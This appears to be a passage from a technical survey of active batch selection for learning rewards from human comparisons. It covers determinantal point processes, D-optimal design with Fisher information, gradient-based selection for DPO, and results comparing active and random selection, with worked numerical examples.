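Taking the scores out of the determinant shows what the two exponents do:

det(L_A)^α = (product of the qᵢ in A)^(2γ) × det(S_A)^α.

A larger γ gives more weight to information, and a larger α gives more weight to diversity. To find the most probable batch, however, we can take the α-th root of this expression without changing which batch comes out highest. That leaves

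(product of the qᵢ in A)^(2γ/α) × det(S_A),

so only the ratio γ/α matters. Biyik and colleagues can therefore ignore α, and they set γ to 1. The unit of information doesn't matter either, because switching from bits to another unit multiplies the determinant of every batch of size b by the same number.

This kernel treats a near-copy with its options swapped as an unrelated query, just as the clustering methods do. Putting the sign-free distance from the previous section into the Gaussian may produce a matrix that is not positive semidefinite. A safe alternative is to add the Gaussian similarity between ψᵢ and −ψⱼ to Sᵢⱼ, then rescale the matrix so that its diagonal entries are 1 again.

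### Three candidates

Suppose the batch holds two queries, and the three candidates have scores of 1, 0.95 and 0.7. The first two are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9. The third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. The table gives the determinant of each pair for several values of γ/α.

| γ/α | First and second | First and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
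| 1 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.057 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.084 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

At an exponent of 1, the pair with the third query has the higher value, 0.7² × 0.99 = 0.49, compared with 0.95² × 0.19 = 0.17 for the redundant pair. At 8, the third query's low score counts so heavily that the redundant pair has the higher value. The switch happens at about 2.7. At zero, the scores have no effect and the choice depends only on similarity.

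In practice the exponent γ may matter less than this example suggests. In an earlier version of this work, *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), Bıyık, Anari and colleagues tuned γ for each of four robot tasks on 100 simulated reward functions. They chose 1 for two tasks, 4 for another and 0 for the driving task, but γ had only a slight effect on learning and they found it hard to pick a best value.

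The reason is probably that the first cut had already reduced 100,000 queries to the 200 with the highest scores, and those scores were presumably close together. If two queries differ by 2% in score, swapping one for the other changes the determinant by only 4% at an exponent of 1. But in a batch of two, replacing a query whose similarity to the other is 0.9 with one whose similarity is 0.5 raises the determinant from 0.19 to 0.75. After a severe first cut, the DPP therefore mostly spreads the batch out, and choosing σ carefully may matter more than choosing γ. Anyone unsure about either value can tune it on simulated users before querying real people, as the researchers did.

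### Drawing a batch or finding the most probable one

A program can draw its batch at random from the DPP or look for the most probable batch (the mode). In the three-candidate example with both exponents at 1, a random draw returns the redundant pair 16% of the time. Raising both exponents to 4 cuts this to about 1%, but the most probable pair stays the same because the ratio between the exponents hasn't changed.

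Exact sampling from a pool of N queries takes on the order of N³ operations, which is a manageable 8 million or so for a shortlist of 200 but about 10¹⁷ for 500,000. An approximate sampler starts with some batch and repeatedly replaces a random member, choosing each replacement with probability proportional to that of the resulting batch. Ohsaka (2021), in *Some Inapproximability Results of MAP Inference and Exponentiated Determinantal Point Processes*, notes that such samplers provably work in reasonable time when α is at most 1. For classifying points in an artificial dataset, Bıyık and colleagues chose α = 4, where this guarantee doesn't apply. Random draws and the approximate mode led to very similar accuracy in that test, and computing the mode was faster because their sampler has to look for a good starting batch anyway. They used the mode for preference queries.

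Finding the exact mode is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every kernel. Checking every batch is impractical, because a shortlist of 200 queries contains about 2 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten. For batches of b queries and some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a determinant within a factor of 2^(cb) of the largest unless P = NP.

### Stepwise selection and its guarantee

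Biyik and colleagues build the batch one query at a time, starting with the highest-scoring query and then adding whichever query gives the largest determinant. Geometrically, each new query multiplies the determinant by the squared length of the part of its arrow that is perpendicular to the arrows of the queries already chosen.

In stepwise selection, an early choice can block a better combination. Suppose the coffee robot has a question about height, a question about speed, and a mixed question whose ψ lies halfway between the other two. The mixed question has a score of 1, and the others each have a score of 0.95. The mixed question has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, which have a similarity of 0.24 to each other. Stepwise selection takes the mixed question first and ends with a pair whose determinant is 0.46, while the height and speed questions together have a determinant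 of 0.77.

Stepwise selection has a weak worst-case guarantee. Ohsaka reports from earlier work that, for a batch of b queries, stepwise selection always comes within a factor of (b!)² of the best determinant. For ten queries, that factor is 1.3 × 10¹³.

The 63% guarantee that stepwise selection has for joint information gain does not apply to the logarithm of the determinant. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, which the logarithm has, but it also requires that adding a query never lowers the total. A comparison scores at most 1 bit, so each addition multiplies the determinant by 1 or less, and its logarithm falls or stays the same. Multiplying the whole kernel by a large constant would satisfy the second condition without changing the choice of batch. But it would also add a large constant to the logarithm, so even a poor batch could reach 63% of the best total.

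Stepwise selection seems to do much better in practice than in theory. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) cites several studies that found stepwise results close to optimal. *On Sampling and Greedy MAP Inference of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes* (2016) gives a simple way to improve the stepwise batch: repeatedly swap one member for one outsider, each time choosing the swap that raises the determinant most, until no swap gives a worthwhile improvement. In the height and speed example, a single swap replaces the mixed question and reaches the best pair.

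Stepwise selection is also fast for large batches. If the program updates its calculations after each pick instead of starting again, choosing b queries from a shortlist of N takes roughly N × b² operations. Choosing 100 queries from 2,000 takes about 20 million operations, whereas computing an exact joint score would require going through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers.

### Maximum coordinate rounding

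Biyik and colleagues also developed a method with a better guarantee, maximum coordinate rounding. It temporarily allows fractions of queries in the batch. Each query i gets a weight vᵢ of zero or more, and the weights add up to b. The program then maximises

g(v) = sum over all batches A of size b of det(L_A) × (product of the vᵢ in A).

If every query in a batch has weight 1 and all other queries have weight 0, g equals the determinant of that batch. The maximum of g is therefore at least as large as the largest determinant of any batch. Because log g is concave, a program can find its maximum without getting stuck at a lower local maximum. The program then adds the query with the largest weight to the batch and solves the problem again for the remaining places.

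In the height and speed example, the weights at the maximum are about 0.29 for the mixed question and 0.86 for each of the others. The method therefore starts with height or speed, adds the other, and finds the best pair.

The proof shows that each pick loses at most a factor of e. Putting a query with positive weight into the batch doesn't lower the value of g at first. The other weights may still add up to nearly b, however, and have to shrink until they add up to b − 1. This divides the value by at most

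(b / (b − 1))^(b − 1) < e.

After b picks, the batch's determinant is within a factor of eᵇ of the best possible, a factor of about 22,000 for ten queries. Multiplying the separate losses without rounding each one up to e reduces this factor to bᵇ/b!, or about 2,800 for ten queries.

Nikolov's earlier method had the same eᵇ guarantee. It drew the batch at random using the weights, which works on average, but the chance of drawing a good batch can be tiny. Avoiding that risk took much more computation, which maximum coordinate rounding does not need.

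Biyik and colleagues compared their rounding method with stepwise selection on 200 random points in a square. They ran the comparison 100 times for batches of three and 100 times for batches of 20. Rounding gave an equal or larger determinant in 93% of the small batches and 97% of the large ones. These figures include ties, so they don't show how often rounding was better. All the points had the same score, so the test measured only diversity.

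The learning experiments still use stepwise selection because rounding takes much more computation for large batches. This seems reasonable. The determinant is only a proxy for joint information gain, so a batch with a somewhat larger determinant won't necessarily teach the system more.

### The six-method comparison

The main evidence for the DPP method comes from the five simulated tasks described earlier: Driver, Tosser, Lunar Lander, Swimmer and Fetch. For each task, Biyik and colleagues generated 500,000 comparisons from trajectories with random actions. All six methods then chose batches of ten from the 200 queries with the highest information gain, estimated from 1,000 posterior samples.

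For each task, the researchers drew 100 random sets of true weights and, for each set, simulated a user who always chose the option with the higher reward. Each user answered six batches, or 60 queries, except in Lunar Lander, where the researchers allowed nine batches because that task has more features.

After each batch, the researchers measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They summarised each simulated user's learning curve by the area under it and compared the methods user by user. This avoids the flaw in the 2018 paper's significance tests.

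| Overall rank | Method | Exceptions to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPP with stepwise selection | Second to successive elimination in Lunar Lander |
| 2 | Successive elimination | Best in Lunar Lander, level with simulated annealing in Driver |
| 3 | Simulated annealing | Behind boundary medoids in Swimmer |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | Ahead of simulated annealing in Swimmer |
| 5 | Medoids | Level with top-scoring selection in Lunar Lander |
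| 6 | Top-scoring selection | Level with medoids in Lunar Lander |

In the four tasks other than Lunar Lander, the DPP method beat every other method with p < 0.005. The p-values show a consistent advantage across simulated users but don't measure its size. Lunar Lander has six features and the other tasks have three or four, so the advantage may not hold for rewards with many features.

Simulated annealing came third in the table, which is surprising because it was the only method that worked directly on the joint information gain. It searches by making random changes to a batch, and early on it accepts some changes that make the batch worse so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers stopped it once it had run for as long as their slowest method. With 1,000 posterior samples, scoring one batch of ten takes about a million multiplications, so annealing could have tried only a tiny fraction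 of the possible batches. Its third place reflects this short search and isn't evidence that determinants are a better goal than joint information.

The comparison omits the most important competitor, stepwise selection by joint information gain, which would have been fast enough for batches of this size. The results show that a DPP is a good way to combine separate scores with distances, but not whether it is better than scoring the batch jointly.

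The 2019 version gives some further support. Bıyık and colleagues scored queries by volume removal instead of information gain, and tested the DPP method against the other four methods without annealing. After 30 queries, the DPP method was significantly better in all four tasks, except for a tie with successive elimination in an artificial system. Three of those tasks reappear in the later comparison, and the same group ran both sets of experiments with simulated users who made no mistakes.

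That paper also proves the same bound on removed volume that successive elimination has. The proof relies on the DPP method putting the highest-scoring query in every batch. That condition fails when γ is 0, the value used for Driver, because all queries then tie for the highest score, so the proof doesn't cover that experiment.

### Perfect answers and chosen features

Tests with simulated users who never make mistakes favour methods that spread the batch out, because asking such a user the same question twice gives no new information. Repeating a question is more useful when answers are noisy, as in the laptop example. With real people, top-scoring selection would therefore probably trail the other methods by less, and the order of those methods might change.

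The DPP kernel can't adjust to this, because noise in the answers affects each query's information gain score but not the similarity matrix. Two identical queries have a determinant of zero however noisy the answers are, so the method will never choose an exact repeat while any other query is available.

Adding a constant to the diagonal of the kernel would help. *PGDG* (2026), which uses a DPP to pick varied movements for training a two-armed robot, adds a small constant. A larger one would make repeats acceptable. If both scores are 1 and the constant is also 1, two identical queries have a determinant of 2² − 1 = 3, compared with 4 for two unrelated queries. The log-determinant formula for joint information in the next section contains such a constant for a principled reason.

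No real person's answers have tested the DPP method in these papers, since the ten-person study used successive elimination.

The method also depends on good features. Biyik and colleagues picked a handful for each task, such as speed, heading angle and distance to the other car, and generated the true rewards from the same features. The distance between ψ vectors therefore reflected something the simulated users might care about. If they had left out a feature that mattered to people, the kernel would have treated as identical two queries that differed only in that feature. The researchers list learning the features as future work.

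### Later work

No independent group seems to have replicated the six-method comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists diversity among the criteria for choosing queries, but it cites only this group's 2018 and 2024 papers for methods designed to select diverse batches. The APReL library of Bıyık and colleagues includes the DPP method and the others, so repeating the comparison with noisy users should take little programming.

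The closest recent work uses clusters instead of determinants. In *DUO*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train simulated robots to walk and handle objects, with an ensemble of neural networks as the reward model. They argue that distances between feature differences make little sense unless the reward is linear. They represent a comparison by the difference in predicted reward between the two recordings at each time step. Two comparisons are then similar if the reward model predicts the same differences at the same time steps.

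The program first discards every query on which all the networks predict the same answer. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability, to favour disagreement between networks over noise in the answers. It then groups the top queries with k-means and takes the one nearest the centre of each group. It chooses the number of groups automatically, so the batch can shrink when the candidates are very similar.

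Feng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods with the same number of questions, even when simulated teachers answer irrationally, and found that each part of their method helped separately. This suggests that diversity can help when rewards are learned and answers are imperfect, the two conditions that the DPP experiments left out. The results don't show whether a DPP would have spread the queries out better than k-means. That would be straightforward to test, because a Gaussian similarity works just as well on sequences of reward differences as on ψ, and the gap between predictions could serve as the score.

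## Choosing batches for language-model reward models

A reward model for a chatbot needs far more answers than one for a coffee-carrying robot. Gleave and Irving (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that one well-known summarising model learned from just under 100,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, they would take one person over four years of full-time work. Projects of this size collect hundreds or thousands of answers per round, from many people at once.

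Exact joint scoring can't handle such batches, because the table of possible joint answers is far too long and the information gain that a small ensemble can measure soon reaches its ceiling. The features are thousands of numbers from inside a large network, so the distance between two ψ vectors may have little to do with anything people care about. Many comparisons also share a prompt, so near-copies are common.

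### Ensembles and repeated prompts

Gleave and Irving fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one language model with 417 million parameters and used it to choose 4,096 of the Reddit summary comparisons. For each pick, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and took the one with the highest score. They tried three scores, including disagreement between the models, and none significantly beat random selection over five runs. Overlap between the chosen comparisons is unlikely to explain this result, because drawing a new random 16 for each pick left little chance of choosing many near-duplicates.

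To examine the scores themselves, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human answers and used it as the labeller, so they knew the true answer probabilities. The ensemble's disagreement about a comparison had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the ensemble's actual error on it. They suspect that the models were too alike because they all started from the same pre-trained network.

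Melo and colleagues worked with the same human answers two years later and tackled the repeated prompts directly. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus to each comparison's separate information gain:

score = information gain + λ × entropy of the chosen prompts, including this one,

where λ sets the weight of the bonus. The program estimates the entropy from distances between prompts in the language model's feature space. A prompt earns a large bonus if it lies in a sparse region and the program has chosen few of its neighbours. After each pick, the program updates only the counts of chosen neighbours and leaves the information gains as they were, so even a large batch takes little computation.

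Over five runs, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit test set and 68% fewer to predict preferences about news articles, which were not in the training data. The reduction on Reddit stayed at 31% to 33% with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. BAL-PM also beat the score-weighted random draws of Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues.

These are some of the best results for active selection with real people's answers. But the bonus depends only on the prompts, so two comparisons with very different prompts count as varied even if both measure whether people prefer shorter summaries. Melo and colleagues also warn that nonsensical prompts can get a high bonus if they are far from everything else.

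### Fisher information for a comparison

Statisticians who design experiments have long used a measure of overlap that applies to the comparisons themselves. Suppose the reward is linear in the network's features, and set β to 1. The Fisher information of a comparison is the matrix

F = p(1 − p) ψψᵀ,

where p is the probability of picking the first option under the current estimate of θ. The entry of ψψᵀ in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of ψ.

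The matrix describes how precisely an answer would determine θ in each direction near the current estimate. Along a unit vector u, the answer adds precision p(1 − p)(u·ψ)². If ψ is (1, −1, 0), an answer gives information about the difference between the first two weights but none about their sum or the third weight.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie (p = 0.5) and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so for the same ψ a tie gives about five times as much Fisher information. The ideal comparison has a large ψ and an uncertain answer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), who brought this approach to chatbot reward models in *Reviving The Classics*, make an analogy to chess, where a match between the world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

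Fisher information adds up over answers that are independent given θ. The inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the remaining error in θ. D-optimal selection chooses the batch that maximises

log det(F₁ + … + F_b),

which makes the region of plausible θ as small as possible in volume. Each comparison covers only one direction, so with 64 features every batch of fewer than 64 comparisons has a determinant of zero. Adding a prior, or enough earlier answers to cover every direction, solves this.

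### Joint information as a determinant

When the belief is a normal distribution, D-optimal selection and joint information gain turn out to be the same thing. Let Σ be the covariance of the belief about θ, with d features. Its entropy in bits is

½ log₂[(2πe)ᵈ det Σ].

The inverse Σ⁻¹ is the precision of the belief. In the normal approximation, each answer adds its Fisher information to the precision, whichever option the person picks. Subtracting the entropy after the batch from the entropy before it gives

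joint gain = ½ log₂ det(Σ⁻¹ + F₁ + … + F_b) − ½ log₂ det(Σ⁻¹).

The last term is the same for every batch. Maximising the joint gain is therefore D-optimal selection with the existing precision included.

A second form has one row per query instead of one per feature. Write wᵢ for pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The identity det(I + AB) = det(I + BA) turns the formula into

joint gain = ½ log₂ det(I + C), with Cᵢⱼ = √(wᵢwⱼ) ψᵢᵀΣψⱼ.

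Here ψᵢᵀΣψⱼ is the covariance between the reward differences of queries i and j under the belief. For a single query, the formula is ½ log₂(1 + w Var(θ·ψ)). When the variance is small, this reduces to the narrow-belief approximation given earlier.

Suppose the belief has a variance of 4 in every direction, and both queries in a batch are ties with ψ vectors of length 1. Each diagonal entry of C is then 0.25 × 4 = 1, and each query gives half a bit on its own. If the two vectors are orthogonal, I + C has 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 4 and the joint gain is 1 bit. If they are parallel, the off-diagonal entries are 1, the determinant is 3 and the joint gain is 0.79 bits. The next table compares these gains with the determinant of a DPP kernel that uses the Gaussian similarity with σ = 1 and a score of 1 for both queries.

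| First ψ | Second ψ | Joint gain in bits | DPP determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.79 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The identity matrix supplies the diagonal constant that the DPP kernel lacked. This constant represents noise in the answers, so a repeated question keeps some value. The joint gain also treats a reversed question as a repeat, while the DPP ranks a question and its reverse above every other pair.

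The overlap shrinks as the belief narrows. With a variance of 0.4 instead of 4, the parallel pair gives only 4% less information than the orthogonal pair.

Because this score is a mutual information, adding a query never lowers it, and the 63% guarantee for stepwise selection applies. Let V be the precision including the queries already in the batch. A new query adds

½ log₂(1 + w ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

The program picks the query with the largest w ψᵀV⁻¹ψ, adds that query's Fisher information to V, and repeats. With 64 features and 20,000 candidates, each pick takes about 80 million multiplications, however many queries are already in the batch. The method doesn't need a table of joint answers, and the number of posterior samples doesn't impose a ceiling.

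The normal approximation is poor when the belief is wide. A comparison can give at most 1 bit, but for two responses with equal expected reward, the formula exceeds 1 bit once the variance of the reward difference is above 12. The formula can therefore overstate the value of early questions. With a neural network, it also leaves out uncertainty about the features.

### D-optimal selection on the last layer

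Shen and colleagues apply these formulas to the last layer of a neural reward model. The earlier layers turn the text into features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them, so the reward is linear in those features. After each round the researchers retrain the whole network. They compared eight selection methods, including these seven:

| Method | What it favours |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | A large determinant of the batch's Fisher information |
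| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, with the information from earlier answers added |
| Design matrix | The same determinant without the factor p(1 − p) |
| Entropy | Predicted answers close to a tie |
| Maximum difference | Large predicted differences in reward |
| Core-set | A subset that trains nearly the same model as the full data |
| BatchBALD | High joint gain estimated from posterior samples |

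The texts came from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and from Anthropic's datasets on helpful and harmless answers. Existing reward models provided the preferences in place of people. Each round started with 500 random prompts with ten answers each, which gives 22,500 possible comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The methods chose batches of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 comparisons from a random 20,000 of these.

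The researchers tested how well the trained reward model ranked 500 new answers to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked answer was. Over five runs, the two D-optimal methods did better than the others and varied less from run to run. The paper shows the advantage in learning curves rather than as a percentage of labels saved. The published version, *Active Reward Modeling*, comes with code and embeddings for rerunning the comparison.

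Shen and colleagues suggest that BatchBALD did worse because a fully Bayesian network needs more assumptions about its prior. Another possible reason is the limit set by the number of posterior samples, since even the smallest batch had 125 comparisons.

Smaller batches worked better for the D-optimal methods, but the other methods showed no clear pattern. Retraining on 10,000 answers took only a few minutes, so Shen and colleagues recommend small batches and frequent retraining. Their recommendation agrees with the earlier rule b = mT/a. With a three-minute refit and 50 people who each take a minute per answer, the rule gives batches of 150.

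The way they build a batch may also favour small batches. They give every candidate a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the determinant would rise with each weight. They then take the candidates with the steepest slopes, or draw candidates at random in proportion to the slopes, instead of using stepwise selection.

Choosing the comparisons with the steepest slopes accounts for overlap with the whole pool but not within the batch. Suppose the pool contains 100 tied comparisons with ψ = (1, 0) and two with ψ = (0, 1). Their slopes are proportional to 1/100 and 1/2, so a batch of two contains both of the rare comparisons and has a determinant of zero. Stepwise selection with a small prior would take one comparison of each kind.

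### Comparing answers to different prompts

Shen and colleagues also let the methods pair answers to different prompts. The reward model usually learned more per label this way, whichever method chose the comparisons. Selection by entropy improved most. Two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal predicted rewards are probably similar in other ways, so ψ is small. Answers to different prompts can be tied and still have very different features.

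This result needs testing with people. A reward model scores every text, so it can compare a poem with an explanation of tax law as readily as it can compare two poems. A person might answer the first comparison almost at random, and the extra noise could cancel the benefit of the larger ψ.

### Questions whose winner is already clear

A D-optimal batch can include comparisons whose winner is already clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticizes D-optimal design, and the related G-optimal design that reduces the largest prediction variance, for using only the width of each confidence interval and not where it lies.

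For example, suppose the 95% interval for one reward difference runs from 1 to 5, and for another from −0.5 to 1. The first interval is wider, but the winner of that comparison is clear. The factor p(1 − p) discounts predictable answers, but not enough here to rank the second comparison higher. The formula for a single query gives the first comparison 0.032 bits and the second 0.025.

*Towards Optimality* instead divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its reward difference, so that labels go to pairs whose winner is in doubt. This makes sense if the reward model only has to rank answers. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences, so it can be worth finding out whether an answer is slightly or much better.

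### Selecting with the chatbot's own gradients

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO's implicit reward for an answer is based on how much more likely the chatbot is to produce it than the chatbot's starting version was. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) choose comparisons for DPO in *ActiveDPO*.

There is no fixed ψ, so they use gradients. For each answer, the program calculates how its implicit reward would change with every weight in the chatbot. Let g be the gradient for one answer minus the gradient for the other. The score of a comparison is

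√(gᵀV⁻¹g),

where V contains the sum of ggᵀ over the comparisons chosen so far. After each pick, the program adds the new ggᵀ to V, even within a batch, so near-copies of that pick lose much of their score. This amounts to stepwise D-optimal selection with g in place of ψ and without the factor p(1 − p). It therefore gives no discount to predictable answers.

A full gradient has billions of entries, so Lin and colleagues calculate gradients only for LoRA weights, which are add-on weights about 1% to 2% of the size of the model. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to 8,192 numbers and approximately preserves dot products. Performance fell with fewer dimensions and levelled off beyond 8,192.

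They also rescale every gradient to length 1, because longer texts tend to have shorter gradients and the program would otherwise select too many short answers. This improved results on long-form questions and made little difference for summaries. However, rescaling discards any information that a gradient's length might have given about the value of a comparison.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B, with Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, the chatbot wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 comparisons, and the program selected 50 of them. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and graded the final chatbots.

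ActiveDPO generally got higher grades from that reward model than random selection and two earlier active methods did. With Llama 2 on the summaries, however, the methods scored about the same by the last round. Lin and colleagues say that selection methods tend to perform alike with larger models and very noisy data. The same reward model also provided the labels and graded the results, so a chatbot could score well by exploiting the reward model's flaws.

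Another of their experiments suggests that the best data depends on the chatbot. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on different halves of a dataset, then trained both on each of three sets of comparisons. One of these sets gave the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other. If this holds more widely, a batch chosen with one model may be poor for training another.

### When random selection does as well

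*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest negative result. The researchers used DPO to train four chatbots of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on freshly generated pairs of the chatbots' own answers. Their active method first selected the prompts on which the chatbot's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 acted as judges. The table gives averages over three runs on the harmlessness task. The win rate is against the chatbot before DPO.

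| Chatbot and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change on benchmarks, random | Change on benchmarks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.20 | −0.78 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma 2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |

The last row is an exception. With random selection, in some Gemma runs the model collapsed and lost much of its general ability, while the active runs stayed stable. Such a collapse may not show up in win rates. In one Gemma run with the Beaver judge, the chatbot was giving only empty answers by the end and still won more than 70% of its comparisons. Lin and colleagues tested a related active method that also did well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama 2.

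This is good evidence against one heuristic, but it doesn't test information gain. Choosing pairs with large reward differences favours predictable answers, which selecting by information gain avoids. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active method and none designed for diversity.

They also object that selection is slow, since each round of selection and training takes about 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The delay matters when a model supplies the labels in moments. But if people do the labelling and one careful answer takes five minutes, saving even a few answers justifies three minutes of computing.

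Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote an answer, a selection rule chose two of the answers, and another language model judged them. The researchers then trained a chatbot, with DPO, and a separate reward model on the judged pairs. The table shows improvements over the starting model. The researchers estimate that differences of less than 0.008 for the chatbot or 0.02 for the reward model could be due to chance.

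| Selection rule | Chatbot benchmarks | Reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax, most uncertain answer probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS, large quality gap in random posterior samples | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB, largest plausible quality gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing by uncertainty was no better than choosing at random for the reward model and clearly worse for the chatbot. But active selection helped when the goal was to find large gaps in quality. With the two gap-based rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random ones.

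A pair with a large gap gives DPO one good answer to encourage and one poor answer to discourage, but the outcome is often predictable, so the comparison may add little information about θ. Information gain is therefore a questionable target for DPO, even with a perfect belief. It is a more natural target for reward models, yet DeltaUCB beat InfoMax there too. InfoMax doesn't subtract noise, and among pairs with equally uncertain rewards, it favours near-ties, where labels are least reliable. A score that subtracts the noise might do better, but Melikidze and colleagues did not test one.

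Selection also helps more than usual with their pool, because answers from 30 models of very different ability vary far more in quality than several answers from one chatbot.

### Why the advantage disappears

Errors in the scores can remove most of the benefit of selection. Suppose the information gains in a pool follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, and the program takes the best of 16 random candidates, as Gleave and Irving did. With perfect scores, its picks would be 35% more informative than average. With scores that have a correlation of 0.36 with the true gains, they would be only 13% more informative. If such a batch also lost a tenth of its information to extra overlap among its queries, it would be about as informative as a random batch.

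Noisy answers make the advantage harder to see, because every method learns slowly and the differences between methods shrink. Noise can also lead to poor choices of queries if the selection rule doesn't subtract it. Gleave and Irving found that the noise varied widely between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty about θ.

Strong base models have less left to learn. Oh and colleagues argue that DPO mostly adjusts the style of a capable chatbot, and that a random sample of the chatbot's own answers already covers what DPO needs. This fits their results, but they didn't vary the strength of the base model while holding everything else fixed. Melo and colleagues tried larger base models and the saving hardly changed, but they were training models to predict preferences, not training a chatbot.

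### What a fair test needs

Random selection is the minimum baseline, and it should get the same pool and number of labels as the active method. Several others help to explain a result:

- Random selection with the same total budget for labels and computing shows whether the active method is worth its cost.
- Random selection with at most one comparison per prompt shows how much of the benefit comes simply from avoiding repeated prompts.
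- Top-scoring selection with the same scores shows whether accounting for overlap helps.
- For DPO, selection by quality gap shows whether information is the right target at all.

The best measure of a reward model is how well it predicts new answers from real people. Evaluating a chatbot requires both benchmarks that would reveal a collapse and a judge that did not supply the chatbot's training labels.

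The test also needs enough runs. With the Skywork judge, win rates in the harmlessness task had a standard deviation of up to about 3 percentage points between runs. With three runs per method, two methods would have to differ by around 7 points for the difference to be clear. A method could therefore save a useful number of labels even if the test shows no significant difference.

A team that already has a labelled dataset can run the comparison without collecting new answers. It hides the existing answers, lets each method choose which ones to reveal, and trains on those. Gleave and Irving used this approach, as did Melo and colleagues. Gleave and Irving caution that it may underestimate active selection, because the method can only choose among existing pairs and can't create more informative ones.

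## Scoring queries with three or more options

In a choice query, the person picks the best of K options. One answer can give at most log₂ K bits of information, so a query with four options can give at most 2 bits.

Suppose the coffee robot can move at four speeds, from A (fastest) to D (slowest). The person either likes speed, which gives A to D rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, or dislikes it, which reverses the rewards. Both are equally likely, and β is 1. Someone who likes speed picks A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. When the answer probabilities are averaged over the belief, the predicted answer has an entropy of 1.909 bits. Of these, 1.367 bits are noise, so the choice query has a gain of 0.542 bits.

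### Rankings as repeated choices

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best option with the usual softmax probabilities, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest in the same way, and continues until one option is left. The probability of the order x₁, x₂, …, x_K is the product of K − 1 softmax terms, where term i is

exp(R(xᵢ)) / [exp(R(xᵢ)) + … + exp(R(x_K))].

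Someone who likes speed gives the order A, B, C, D with probability 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313.

The chain rule for mutual information splits the gain of a ranking in the same way. With cᵢ for the i-th pick,

I(θ; ranking) = I(θ; c₁) + I(θ; c₂ | c₁) + … + I(θ; c_{K−1} | c₁, …, c_{K−2}).

Each term is the information gain from one choice among the remaining options after updating the belief on the earlier picks, averaged over the possible earlier picks. For the four speeds, the three choices add 0.542, 0.207 and 0.083 bits, so the full ranking gives 0.832 bits.

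In a top-m answer, the person names only the best m options, in order. Its gain is the sum of the first m terms. A best-and-worst answer leaves out the order of the options in between, so the program finds its probability by adding up the probabilities of all rankings with those options first and last.

| Answer about the four speeds | Possible answers | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | 4 | 0.542 |
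| Best two, in order | 12 | 0.749 |
| Best and worst | 12 | 0.812 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 0.832 |

Here the best-and-worst answer gives nearly as much information as the full ranking, because the two kinds of people differ most at the two ends of the list.

The best-and-worst figure depends on how people choose the worst option. Under Plackett-Luce, someone who likes speed ranks D last 70% of the time. If they picked the worst option first, using a softmax over the negated rewards, they would pick D 64% of the time. The answer model should match the order in which the interface asks people to choose. The APReL library of Bıyık and colleagues implements single choices and full rankings, and lets users add other query types and answer models.

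### How an extra option can reduce the gain

Suppose θ has two equally likely values. Options A and B have rewards of 2 and 0 under the first value, and 0 and 2 under the second. Comparing A and B gives 0.473 bits of information about θ. Now suppose the query also includes an option C that has the same reward under both values.

| Options | Gain from picking the best | Gain from ranking them all |
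|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| A, B and C, with C at 1 | 0.357 | 0.525 |
| A, B and C, with C at 6 | 0.010 | 0.473 |

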